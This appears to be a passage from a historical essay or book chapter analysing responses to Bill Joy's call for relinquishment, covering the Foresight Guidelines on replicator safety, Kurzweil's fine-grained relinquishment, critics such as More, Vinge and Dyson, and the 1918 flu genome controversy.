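Work on the Foresight Guidelines was under way more than a year before Joy's essay, so they were not originally a reply to it. Twelve people, including Drexler, Merkle, Jacobstein and Reynolds, worked on them at a workshop in Monterey on 19–21 February 1999. Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to Congress that June. In January 2000 Jacobstein presented the guidelines in a talk at Stanford, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, along with risks that he said researchers did not usually discuss.

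The participants were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when *Wired* published Joy's essay. They invited Joy to a session on the draft in May, and the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists him among those present. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The public version, released on 14 June, includes a milder form of this idea, in which insurers could offer discounts to organisations that certify that they follow the rules. Joy and the institute could evidently work together on safety measures while disagreeing about relinquishment.

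That version, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, combines general principles with rules for design. The Guidelines call for restricting the tools for building molecular machines, where possible, to responsible people who have agreed to the Guidelines. Anyone could have the finished products, except those that threatened global security. The Guidelines also call for giving less access to patents, technology and markets to governments, companies and individuals who refuse to follow responsible rules.

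### How to build a replicator that cannot escape

The guidelines' main rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". A self-copying machine needs materials, energy and instructions, and a designer can make it depend on people for any of these.

The simplest method is to make the machine need something that nature does not supply, such as an artificial fuel or "vitamin", so that if it escapes, it soon runs out and stops. At Asilomar, Brenner had proposed much the same thing for bacteria. The machine's usual raw material could also limit the danger. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that although a diamond-like assembler and a living cell both consist largely of carbon, the assembler would get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane. If it could process only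 acetylene, it could not use plants or other living things as raw material.

Unlike bacteria, the machines in Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would not carry the instructions for copying themselves. A central computer would transmit each step to all of them, and they would carry it out together. A machine that drifted out of range would have the tools to copy itself but no instructions, and an operator could stop all the machines by switching off the transmitter. Freitas and Merkle thought this design would virtually eliminate the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting.

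Some machines might still need to carry their own blueprints, and the Guidelines call for encrypting these to keep the machines from evolving. Suppose that a replicator makes a billion copies and that one in a million contains an error, giving about a thousand variants. With an ordinary blueprint, most variants would probably not work, but a few might work slightly differently, and one that could do without its artificial vitamin would have a large advantage. With the recommended encryption, any copying error produces a random blueprint when the machine decodes it. Almost every variant would then be useless, with no advantage for natural selection to favor.

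The drafters added lesser safeguards, including expiry dates, audit trails that record each act of replication, and wiring that prevents the parts of a machine from working separately. They recommended using several together, so that one failure would not be enough to release a replicator.

If the machines work as designed, these measures protect rather well against accidents but much less against sabotage. An engineer who wants a replicator to survive in the wild can leave out the vitamin, put the blueprint on board and keep the encryption key. Reynolds, who helped draft the Guidelines, rated such protections as probably effective against accidents but only "helpful (though not insuperable)" against abuse.

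### What changed by 2004

Jacobstein rewrote the text for version 4, which the institute issued in October 2004. The biggest change came from *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper that Drexler and Chris Phoenix published that year. They argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-standing replicators. Small machines fixed in place, like the robots on an assembly line, could make parts that larger machines would join into products. The revised *Foresight Guidelines* compare such a machine, when removed from the factory, to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

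| Subject | June 2000 | October 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | Acceptable if they cannot copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment | Manufacturing systems use none; any other use needs approval and controlled conditions |
| Evolution of replicators | "Discouraged" | Replicators must be incapable of it |
| Form of the text | Principles and design rules | Scorecards on which researchers, companies and regulators rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each item |
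| Outside inspection | A possible means of enforcement in future | A condition for using advanced forms of the technology |
| Weapons treaties | Adding nanotechnology "might seem appropriate" but could handicap countries that obey | Adding nanotechnology as such would be "inappropriate"; adding particular uses of it may be right |
| A ban that is 99.99% effective | "Would" lead to development by those who evade it | "Could" do so |

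The change on replicators weakens Joy's case about nanotechnology, because he had grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together on the grounds that all three could copy themselves. If manufacturers can get the benefits without self-copying machines, the dangerous part of the field becomes easier to separate from the rest, and people could give it up without losing much. The 2004 guidelines come close to recommending that they do so.

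Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who had reviewed the Guidelines, went further in his 2000 paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. He analysed how fast replicators could consume the living world and recommended an immediate international moratorium on building machines that copy themselves while foraging for their own materials, with exemptions for biological work and computer simulations. At least one expert in Foresight's circle therefore accepted a ban, provided it was narrow.

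But a factory that can make almost anything might also make a replicator. Jacobstein admitted in 2006 that a sophisticated terrorist group could, "with considerable difficulty", engineer one to spread in the wild. The 2004 text also predicted that the technology would produce high-performance aircraft and precision munitions cheaply. An arms race in such weapons would not require self-replicating machines, so the rules about replicators would not prevent it.

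### Gene splicing as a success story

The Foresight Institute added gene splicing, which Joy had not discussed, to the argument. Its June 2000 guidelines cite the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as self-regulation by the biotechnology community and as proof that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective". The drafters were particularly impressed that privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review even though they did not have to.

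The guidelines do not mention Asilomar by name, or the pause that preceded it. Lewis later wrote that they explicitly refer to the precedent of Asilomar, but the reference is to the rules that came out of the conference. Reynolds made the connection explicit in 2003, when he described the Monterey workshop as having "the Asilomar experience as a guide" and recounted the history from Berg's first doubts to the NIH rules. He called the resulting system the most successful example of technology control in the previous century.

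Asilomar can be read as a precedent for stopping research, if one starts with the Berg letter, or for continuing it safely, if one starts with the NIH guidelines. Foresight accepted it as evidence for its own position, and the later history largely supports Foresight, since most of the work resumed under rules that people followed. Reynolds allowed that a moratorium on specific aspects of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate, as it had been for early biotechnology, but in 2003 he thought one would "keep us in the dark" without making anyone safer.

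"Self-regulation" is also a generous description, because the NIH enforced its rules through its grants. Reynolds praised what lawyers call soft law, the professional habits and expectations that people follow without a threat of punishment. He thought it could turn a whole profession into regulators who would notice misconduct that officials would miss. The biologists had such habits, but they also depended on NIH funding.

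### The argument from the last evader

Foresight's first argument against a treaty, made in 2004, was that molecular nanotechnology "is not a weapon, but a productive technology with broad applications". It compared the field with chemistry rather than chemical weapons, and with biotechnology rather than biological weapons. On this view, adding the whole field to a weapons treaty would confuse a technology with the weapons it could be used to make.

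This is a sound objection to banning the field but a poor one to controlling it. Atomic energy was also productive, yet the consultants of 1946 designed a scheme to control it, based on uranium. Jacobstein's version is better because it takes this into account. He noted that limits on atomic weapons had been partly effective because the raw materials were scarce, whereas mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. He also cited the case Joy had passed over, the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

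In their second argument, the drafters granted that a perfect ban could, in theory, avoid the risks, but said that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. If 10,000 groups around the world could build a dangerous replicator, such a ban would stop 9,999 of them and leave one with no competitors.

Whether that is worse than no ban depends on assumptions that the drafters did not spell out:

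- The remaining group can finish the work alone, although the 9,999 others no longer publish results, train staff or sell equipment.
- It is more dangerous than the groups that stopped, or at least no safer.
- One success is enough, because nobody can contain the result.
- Without the ban, some of the other groups would have built an effective defence in time.

The second assumption is plausible, because a group that breaks a worldwide ban is unlikely to be the most careful of the 10,000. The first is doubtful for a technology that was decades away and needed advances in several sciences. A ban that left one group working in secret might delay the technology by many years, and that delay could be valuable even if the group eventually succeeded.

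The argument is also much stronger for deliberate attacks than for accidents. Suppose each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in any year. With all 10,000 groups at work, the yearly chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. With only one at work, it is 0.01 percent. Even if the group that evades the ban is a hundred times as careless as the rest, the yearly risk is only 1 percent. A ban that fails to stop one group can still remove nearly all the danger from accidents, which Joy feared as well as attacks.

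The argument then depends on the fourth assumption, that defence would work if responsible groups were free to develop it. Joy denied this in 2000. Yudkowsky was just as pessimistic about nanotechnology, though he thought AI much less risky. Early in 2001 he wrote to a mailing list that he could see no way of developing nanotechnology that did not end in a short war. If they were right, the 9,999 law-abiding groups would offer no protection against the last one, and would add their own accidents. The change from "would" to "could" in 2004 is appropriate because the argument depends on so many assumptions.

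### Reynolds and the window of vulnerability

Reynolds's 2003 article names four problems with prohibition. One is that a ban would have to be perfect. He repeated the argument that even a nearly complete ban would leave the technology to those who evaded it, but raised the figure to 99.999 percent effective. He expected the evaders to be secret projects sponsored by rogue states, which would gain a monopoly and leave the rest of the world unable to respond.

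The others are more practical. A ban defined narrowly enough to cover only assemblers would still allow all the research that leads up to them, while a broad definition would take in chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Research was also easy to hide, because its main tools were computers and scanning microscopes, which laboratories often built themselves. Inspectors would have no enrichment plants or unusual chemicals to look for. And officials would have to approve any research near the boundary in advance, which would slow honest scientists without doing much to stop dishonest ones.

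Reynolds expected telltale equipment to appear once the technology was more advanced, but thought a ban would be too late by then. He also opposed confining the research to secret military programmes, which he thought would produce less reliable machines and could place a cure for cancer or ageing under Pentagon control.

His best-known argument came in a reply to Joy soon after the *Wired* essay. He suggested that the world might have too little technology rather than too much. Dangerous uses may have an advantage while nanotechnology is new, but people can probably contain them once it matures. Limits could hold back constructive uses, "lengthening the window of vulnerability", a phrase that the Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes from his article.

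The window is the time between the first dangerous use and the first adequate defence. For example, if an attacker could build a replicator in 2030 without restrictions and defenders could stop it by 2035, the window would last five years. If a ban delayed the attacker by two years and the defenders by ten, the window would run from 2032 to 2045 and last thirteen years. If it delayed both by ten years, the window would open later but still last five years. Reynolds's conclusion therefore holds only if limits slow defenders more than attackers. That is likely where attackers ignore the law and need little from the open scientific community, but less likely where they depend on published research, as a small terrorist group probably would. He also assumed that the window would eventually close, which requires that an adequate defence be possible.

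Reynolds helped draft the Guidelines and sat on Foresight's board, so his favourable view of them is no surprise. He found some unexpected support in a study that Greenpeace, the environmental group, had commissioned from a researcher at Imperial College London. The study described a moratorium on nanotechnology as "unpractical and probably damaging", but warned that one might come anyway if the industry did not regulate itself. Reynolds valued the Guidelines partly as a way to prevent hasty legislation of that kind.

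### Lewis on why an Asilomar would have been premature

James Lewis, a biochemist who wrote for Foresight's blog, examined Asilomar, the gene-splicing precedent, in a July 2009 talk to a nanotechnology workshop. He thought Asilomar had succeeded because it dealt with one immediate question about an existing technology, and because research could not go forward until somebody answered that question.

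Self-replicating nanotechnology met neither condition. It was still decades away, most scientists were sceptical of it, and no experiment planned for the next ten years needed rules about escaped replicators. Lewis thought nanomaterials were the closer parallel in 2009. These were very small particles and fibres already on sale, some of which might harm health. Conferences like Asilomar would become appropriate for replicators as progress made the technology more credible.

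Lewis criticised Foresight's 2000 Guidelines for concentrating on the wrong danger. Drexler had recognised by 1988 that accidental gray goo was a distraction, yet the Guidelines focused heavily on replication. Lewis was more concerned about surveillance, and about how people would earn a living if AI took over the professions and molecular factories made all the goods.

Lewis said plainly that Asilomar gives no guidance on handling complex issues before the technology arrives, which is hard to reconcile with Foresight's use of the precedent. Foresight's 2000 guidelines cited the NIH guidelines as evidence that people can prepare in advance, but the biologists had prepared for experiments they were about to do. Lewis's point counts equally against Joy, who wanted people to decide before anyone had built a replicator. If serious discussion has to wait until the technology is near, and if Reynolds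 was right that prohibition is by then too late, there may be no moment at which people are both willing and able to stop it.

### Who would follow the rules

Guidelines bind only the people who adopt them, so the objection that a single evader can defeat a treaty also applies to Foresight's own policy. If 9,999 groups out of 10,000 build only safe replicators, the last can still build another kind. Kurzweil, who endorsed the Guidelines, acknowledged in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that the Asilomar rules had worked well for over 25 years but would not restrain a would-be bioterrorist. Jacobstein wrote in 2006 that a determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls, and that stopping one might take active monitoring and an immune system. Against deliberate misuse, the institute therefore still relied on the active shield proposed in 1986, which nobody knew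 how to build.

One advantage of the Guidelines over a ban here is that the 9,999 keep learning and might be able to respond. Honest developers are also more likely to follow a rule that burdens them little than one that ends their work. The drafters warned that overly strict rules would drive research underground.

Even honest developers were slow to sign up. The drafters had hoped that organisations sponsoring the research would adopt the Guidelines. Jacobstein reported in 2006 that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult", though he believed the text had started a useful dialogue. Users of the 2004 scorecards marked themselves, and no outside body checked the marks. Nobody had built an assembler, so nobody could find out whether developers would follow the rules when breaking them was profitable. Meanwhile, from July 2005, the institute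 helped to prepare international standards on matters such as terminology and measurement, according to its *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*.

The drafters hoped the voluntary Guidelines would become specific enough to support a legal framework, possibly with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties. Such a framework would include many of the inspectors Joy had asked for, but they would check how people built replicators rather than whether anyone was studying them.

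Martine Rothblatt, a satellite-radio entrepreneur, complained in 2006 that nearly half of the Guidelines dealt with self-replication, even though the drafters considered self-replication unnecessary. She proposed a treaty to create an international organisation with the exclusive right to produce self-replicators. Countries would own shares in it, its laboratories on different continents would compete, and it would take part in inspections worldwide. Except for the competition, the scheme resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. But the Authority would have controlled uranium, whereas Rothblatt's organisation would have had to find secret laboratories that needed little more than carbon and a good microscope.

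## Kurzweil, Max More and other critics on how much to give up

The Foresight Guidelines called on engineers to give up one kind of machine and keep the rest of nanotechnology. Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, built a more general reply on the same idea. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil accepted nearly all of Joy's warning. He thought that college laboratories could soon make designer diseases and that self-copying nanomachines would probably follow in twenty years or more. He also doubted that anyone could count on robots smarter than people to stay friendly.

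Kurzweil often found himself defending Joy against sceptics. At a discussion at Harvard, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist said that nobody would see runaway nanotechnology for a hundred years. Kurzweil wrote in Partisan Review (2002) that this was a good estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every ten years. On that assumption, a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take about thirty years.

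Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy differed on the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology people should give up at a time.

### From all technology to single designs

Kurzweil distinguished three levels of relinquishment. The broadest, advocated by Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was to renounce all technology. The second, which Kurzweil took to be Joy's position, was to give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil favoured the third, "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would give up specific dangerous designs but let other work in the field continue. His examples were machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, which the Foresight Institute had already proposed to rule out, and replicators that carry their own copying instructions.

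Almost nobody wanted to give up all technology, so Kurzweil's case depends on his reasons for not giving up whole fields. One reason was that nanotechnology had no single project to stop, because it resulted from a long trend towards smaller parts, pursued by many projects with different goals. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told Congress that devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He argued that giving up nanotechnology would therefore mean giving up essentially all technology under a totalitarian government.

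This argument is convincing if "nanotechnology" means anything with very small parts. But Joy feared assemblers, and shrinking computer chips does not by itself produce an assembler. Kurzweil's own fine-grained policy assumes that people can tell a dangerous replicator from a chip.

He also called relinquishment "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". That explains why one company or country is unlikely to stop alone. If all of them stopped together, they would lose the products, but none would lose ground to a competitor. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect that people will not agree to stop than to think that they should not.

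Kurzweil's moral objection was the loss of cures. He asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that researchers were cancelling new treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same techniques. He quoted Kaczynski with approval on how closely the good and bad parts of technology depend on each other, since medicine needs chemistry, physics and computing. But that dependence should also make it difficult to separate safe designs from dangerous ones. Kurzweil could reply that an engineer can use the same chemistry to build either a safe device or an unsafe one. His policy would then mostly restrain engineers who already want to build the safe one.

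Finally, Kurzweil expected a ban on a field to drive the work underground and leave only terrorists with the expertise. Like the Foresight Institute's argument about the last evader, this assumes that a few groups could replace everyone who stopped, which fits badly with his view that progress comes from a great many projects. Terrorists would be more likely to succeed if neighbouring fields stayed open and kept publishing. The narrow ban Kurzweil preferred would leave those fields open, which would help terrorists but also let honest researchers work on defences.

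Kurzweil did not think fine-grained relinquishment was enough. In a letter in *Wired*'s July 2000 issue, he wrote that it would only provide more time to develop defensive technologies. He also wanted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance, though he acknowledged that the surveillance would be hard to reconcile with privacy.

### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. They were self-copying, wholly artificial, and had not existed a few decades earlier. Some people feared that the first viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but programmers developed a kind of immune system against them. Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers and networks, though he did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

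Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the risk that worried Joy. Comparing average harm with average benefit is a sensible way to decide whether computers are worth having, because users recover from the many small losses they cause. It is a poor way to judge a technology that might do no harm for years and then cause a loss from which nobody recovers.

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his argument. Because viruses are not deadly, he argued, more people are willing to release them, and everyone else is fairly relaxed about the danger. People would respond far more intensely to something that could kill on a large scale.

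Both parts of this answer are plausible, but wanting to respond does not make a quick response possible. A software company can send the same repair to millions of machines within days, and a user can disconnect a computer or restore its files from a copy. A new vaccine takes much longer, and nobody can restore a person from a copy. Programmers also learned from attacks that did limited damage. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil described the defence against computer viruses as having grown through "incremental responses to each new challenge", an approach people can use only if they survive each challenge.

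Joy drew a different conclusion from the same history, saying in the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003) that people were just lucky nobody had sent around a virus that erased their disk drives. If so, the damage was low because of the attackers' restraint as well as the defenders' skill.

By 2003 Kurzweil had revised the argument. He told Congress that some software failures could kill, since hospitals and aircraft depended on software. He also pointed out that programmers had succeeded in an almost unregulated industry, whereas researchers developing a defence against a new disease would need regulators' approval and could not test it by infecting people. Since a bioterrorist would face no such delay, Kurzweil concluded that regulators should move faster. But the contrast also makes the programmers' success weak evidence about biology, which he considered the most immediate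 danger.

### More's two claims

Max More had replied to Joy earlier and more angrily. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which the Extropy Institute published on 7 May, he accused Joy of frightening the public without reading the work of people who had spent years on these problems. He claimed that relinquishment was both unworkable and unethical.

Max More argued that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and military strength. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he saw little hope of them stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). He warned that forcing people to comply would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". More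 credited Kurzweil with the idea of fine-grained relinquishment and accepted it as a voluntary measure, but he expected reckless developers to refuse even that. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster.

More began his ethical claim by comparing relinquishment to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may win an eternity in heaven. Relinquishment looks like an equally good bet only if it would probably work and require little sacrifice, and More denied both. Billions of people were ill, hungry or in pain, and the technologies might help them. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because they are used to it.

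A rough calculation shows how far the ethical claim depends on the practical one. In 2000 about 50 million of the world's 6 billion people died each year. Suppose, generously to More, that relinquishment delayed by ten years a technology that would have prevented all these deaths. About 500 million people, or 8 percent of the population, would die because of the delay. Counting only people then alive, relinquishment would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 8 percentage points. One of the estimates Joy cited put that chance at 30 percent or more, so a reduction of this size is conceivable if relinquishment works, but More put its chance of working at practically zero.

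More had one ethical argument that does not depend on this. Drawing on Nietzsche, he wrote that he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", so relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival. People may reasonably take that gamble with their own lives, but it is much harder to justify taking it for everyone else, including the many people who, as More said, desperately need material and medical help.

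More also warned that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament", because responsible people would give up their capabilities while hateful and authoritarian ones kept theirs. He did not discuss Joy's main example, Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, which was also unilateral but gave up weapons the government did not think it needed. More's warning applies to technologies that protect those who have them. But an AI or a replicator that escaped its makers' control would endanger them as much as anyone, and building it first would not protect them.

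### Whether nuclear proliferation supports More or Joy

More was right that controls had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, but the spread had been slow. Eight countries had them by 2000, 55 years after Hiroshima, while President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. South Africa had built a few bombs and dismantled them. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil doubted that any informed observer in the 1960s would have predicted forty years without another nuclear attack.

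Whether slow nuclear proliferation counts as a failure of control depends on the purpose of control. If a single new owner is enough to cause disaster, slow proliferation still ends badly. If the aim is to gain time, as Kurzweil's was with fine-grained relinquishment, half a century with so few nuclear powers is a considerable success. Max More argued that if control failed in an easy case, it would fail in a hard one. His argument is much weaker if control partly succeeded in the easy case.

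The record on nuclear proliferation doesn't give Joy much support either, because by his own account genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not need scarce materials like plutonium or enriched uranium. The countries that restrained the spread of nuclear weapons also kept their own. So while slow proliferation is fairly good evidence that powerful states can limit how many others acquire a technology that depends on scarce materials, it is poor evidence that everyone will forgo one that doesn't.

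### Vinge on enforcement

*Wired* printed some ten pages of letters about Joy's essay, and a mailing-list post, *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), quotes several. Most of the 85 readers who responded were favourable to Joy, which disappointed the poster. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge liked the idea of granularity but saw a problem with enforcing it, writing that "categories of relinquishment that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad".

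If finding hidden nanomachines takes other nanomachines, the inspectors must keep the technology that everybody else has given up. This gives them a power that nobody outside can match or easily check. The consultants of 1946 accepted something similar when they proposed that their international authority continue research on atomic explosives.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil endorsed the Foresight rule against machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, but he made exceptions for probes to explore other planetary systems and for defensive nanomachines. He thought the defenders would eventually have to multiply in the open to keep up with attackers. Robert Freitas disagreed, and thought that standby factories could make enough defenders that did not copy themselves. If Kurzweil was right, defense would require the kind of machine that the rule, his leading example of fine-grained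 relinquishment, would forbid. In an imaginary conversation in the book, Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker made the defenders copy themselves without end. Kurzweil answers that "we'll have to be careful about that".

Some restraints can be enforced without the technology they forbid. The NIH enforced its gene-splicing rules by controlling grants, and Nixon closed an American germ weapons programme without needing such weapons. Vinge's worry is most serious where people can work in secret and only the forbidden technology can detect or defeat what they make.

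### Two objections to forecasting

John Seely Brown, a computer researcher at Xerox, and his co-author Paul Duguid thought that both Joy and the optimists predicted the future from technology alone. In 1940, the physicist R. M. Langer had forecast that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars and family rockets. In 1974, experts still expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Brown and Duguid attributed such mistakes to leaving out politics, cost, protest and regulation.

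Brown and Duguid's best recent example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until protests in Europe and India, boycotts and new rules changed its prospects within a few years. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions after the corn turned up where it should not have been. Brown and Duguid concluded that society has ways of restraining technology that Joy had overlooked, and that it could create more. They pointed to the new laws and associations that Americans created in the early twentieth century in response to cars, telephones and crowded cities.

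The food example shows that the public can restrain companies that need customers. It is less reassuring about a military laboratory or a lone attacker, because neither needs customers. Joy also doubted that institutions could keep pace, telling Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture. Brown and Duguid's reassurance about robots is much less convincing now, because it relied on machines being unable to learn significantly or hold a real conversation. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing people at zero on a scale of zero to five.

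Michael Dertouzos of MIT objected to forecasting itself. His MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) called it arrogant to think that human logic could anticipate the effects of what people do. Kurzweil wrote in to say that he too rejected relinquishment but thought Dertouzos's scepticism shortsighted. In the exchange that followed, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the two men gave opposite reasons for rejecting it. Kurzweil believed that he could foresee powerful technologies and that people could manage them, while Dertouzos believed that nobody knew whether machines would ever be intelligent, so nobody should give up research because of a guess.

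Dertouzos also argued that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. This does not answer Joy, who was worried about how much harm each evil person could do. If one person in a million wants to kill as many others as possible, a world of 6 billion has 6,000 such people, whatever the technology. They could kill 60,000 people with weapons that kill ten each, but everyone with weapons that kill a million each.

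### Dyson and the recombinant DNA pause

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy in January 2001 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The organisers asked him to take an extreme libertarian position against Joy's extreme caution. Dyson published an account of the debate in The New York Review of Books on 13 February 2003, as part of a review of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about runaway nanorobots.

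Dyson began by saying that Joy had ignored biologists' long record of regulating dangerous work. Without naming Asilomar, he described how they had stopped gene-splicing experiments, agreed on rules and forbidden the most dangerous experiments. He called this "a shining example of responsible citizenship", much as Joy had called the renunciation of germ weapons a shining example of relinquishment. The Foresight Institute had cited the later NIH guidelines in June 2000, but Dyson appears to have been the first to use the pause itself as an argument against Joy.

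Dyson's account contains some errors. He dated the discovery of gene splicing to 1975, credited the call for a moratorium to Maxine Singer and Paul Berg, and said the moratorium stopped all such experiments for ten months. Singer did not sign the Berg letter of 1974, which covered only two types of experiment, and the pause lasted about seven months. Kurzweil's 2005 book gives the same date, names and duration, and adds that the moratorium led to guidelines agreed at Asilomar. Kurzweil probably took the story from Dyson or from a source they shared.

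Kevin Finneran also discussed Dyson's version in *Weapons and Hope*, an editorial in the spring 2003 *Issues in Science and Technology*. He summarised it as advice to proceed and deal with dangers when they emerge. The biologists did nearly the opposite, since they paused before anyone had come to harm.

The pause supports Dyson less clearly than he suggested, since the biologists were also holding back from research, as Joy wanted. The New Atlantis also criticised Reynolds's use of Asilomar as a model, because the scheme deliberately left out many possible misuses. Joy feared misuse at least as much as accidents.

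Dyson largely agreed with Joy on germ weapons. He gave a similar account of the American decision to give them up, but added that the biologist Matthew Meselson persuaded his neighbour and friend Henry Kissinger, who then persuaded Nixon. Dyson acknowledged the Soviet violations of the 1972 convention but thought the world was far better off with the treaty than without it.

His real objection was to censorship. Joy had published five first steps in the Washington Post after the *Wired* essay:

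- an oath by scientists, engineers and company leaders not to work on weapons of mass destruction
- an international body to examine the dangers of new technologies in public
- stricter liability for companies, backed by insurance
- international control of knowledge and technologies too dangerous for commercial release
- relinquishment of those so dangerous that nobody should ever have them

Dyson opposed the last two. He compared them to the licensing of books, which John Milton had attacked in *Areopagitica* in 1644. Milton, writing in an age of religious wars, accepted that books could do terrible harm, but he wanted the authorities to act against a book only after it had done harm. Dyson suggested replacing the word "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

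The comparison works for experiments whose harm is limited. If an engineered disease kills a large part of the population, punishing its maker afterwards comes too late to protect them. Dyson's own example from biology also counts against him, because the scientists of 1974 acted before any harm occurred. He could fairly answer that they restrained themselves, whereas Milton was writing about restrictions imposed by the state. The dispute is then over who decides, and by December 2003 Joy was telling Reiss that he wanted scientific communities to police themselves rather than have the government do it.

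### Insurance, guilds and the 1918 flu

Joy left Sun in September 2003. He told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay but was publishing neither of the two book manuscripts he had written. The first was a warning, which he thought people no longer needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second proposed remedies, but he was "not satisfied with the prescriptions that I have".

The remedies Joy did discuss were narrower than those in his essay. Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT* quotes a New York Times Magazine article in which Joy proposed that companies doing research their peers considered risky should have to insure against catastrophe. He also proposed that guilds of scientists could limit access to dangerous ideas, so that nobody could simply look up the genetic code of the plague. He put the chance of a "civilization changing event" as high as 50 percent and thought "we need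 a little bit of stop right now".

Compulsory insurance would charge laboratories a yearly premium for remote risks. If a laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills 100 million people, the average toll is 100 deaths a year. At $5 million a life, the premium would be $500 million, enough to close almost any laboratory. But no insurer could pay the $500 trillion claim if the disease escaped, so the premium would in effect be a tax. Its size would be an informed guess, because nobody has the data to tell one chance in a million from one in a billion.

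In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil were brought together by a practical case, the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus by scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. Hathaway (2005) reported in *Scientists Resurrect Deadly Flu Virus* that the scientists hoped to learn how to predict and fight the next epidemic, and that they thought the old strain was probably no longer a significant threat. The government put the virus's full genome in a public database, as the journal *Science* required before publishing the research.

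Kurzweil called for the removal of the published 1918 flu genome on 9 October, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005). Eight days later, in the New York Times article *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called its publication "extremely foolish". They considered the genome more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, partly because someone who had it would not need plutonium or enriched uranium and could add the virus's eight genes to an ordinary flu virus. Their other reason was that a bomb in a city might kill a million people, while a contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions.

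They proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as which mutation made the virus so virulent, but share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and a new "Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Their proposal restricts who may have certain knowledge, which falls short of Joy's original idea of not pursuing it. They did not argue that the scientists should have left the virus alone.

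The article was a bigger step for Kurzweil than for Joy. In the book he published that year, Kurzweil argued that people had controlled computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available to responsible practitioners, and that restricting it would have made matters worse. The two positions are compatible only if somebody can identify the responsible practitioners and keep the knowledge from everyone else, which software developers had never needed to do.

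### How far Joy and Kurzweil converged

Kurzweil rejected any attempt to give up a major field, but he wrote in his book that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" like the one in genetics might be necessary from time to time. He credited the Asilomar guidelines with thirty years free of reported accidents. He thought nanotechnology was unlikely to need a moratorium, and he complained that a more recent one, on transplanting animal organs into people, could delay help for millions.

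Joy moved towards Kurzweil on defence. In 2000 he had described shields against the new technologies as hopeless. By the time Huang interviewed him for *How much do we need to know?* (2006), his venture capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation, including new antivirals, faster vaccines and better surveillance. It had also committed $100 million to new materials, and Joy praised carbon nanotubes for their use in making clean water and fuel cells. He had said in May 2000 that he would not work on nanotechnology. Nanotubes are not assemblers, though, and by investing selectively he was making the sort of distinction Kurzweil had urged on him.

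Joy now said he did not expect humanity to become extinct this century, although it "could make a pretty big mess". He wanted to replace the existing approval process for new drugs with a system in which insurers priced the risks, and he described this change as "less regulation and more accountability". Kurzweil, too, wanted faster approval.

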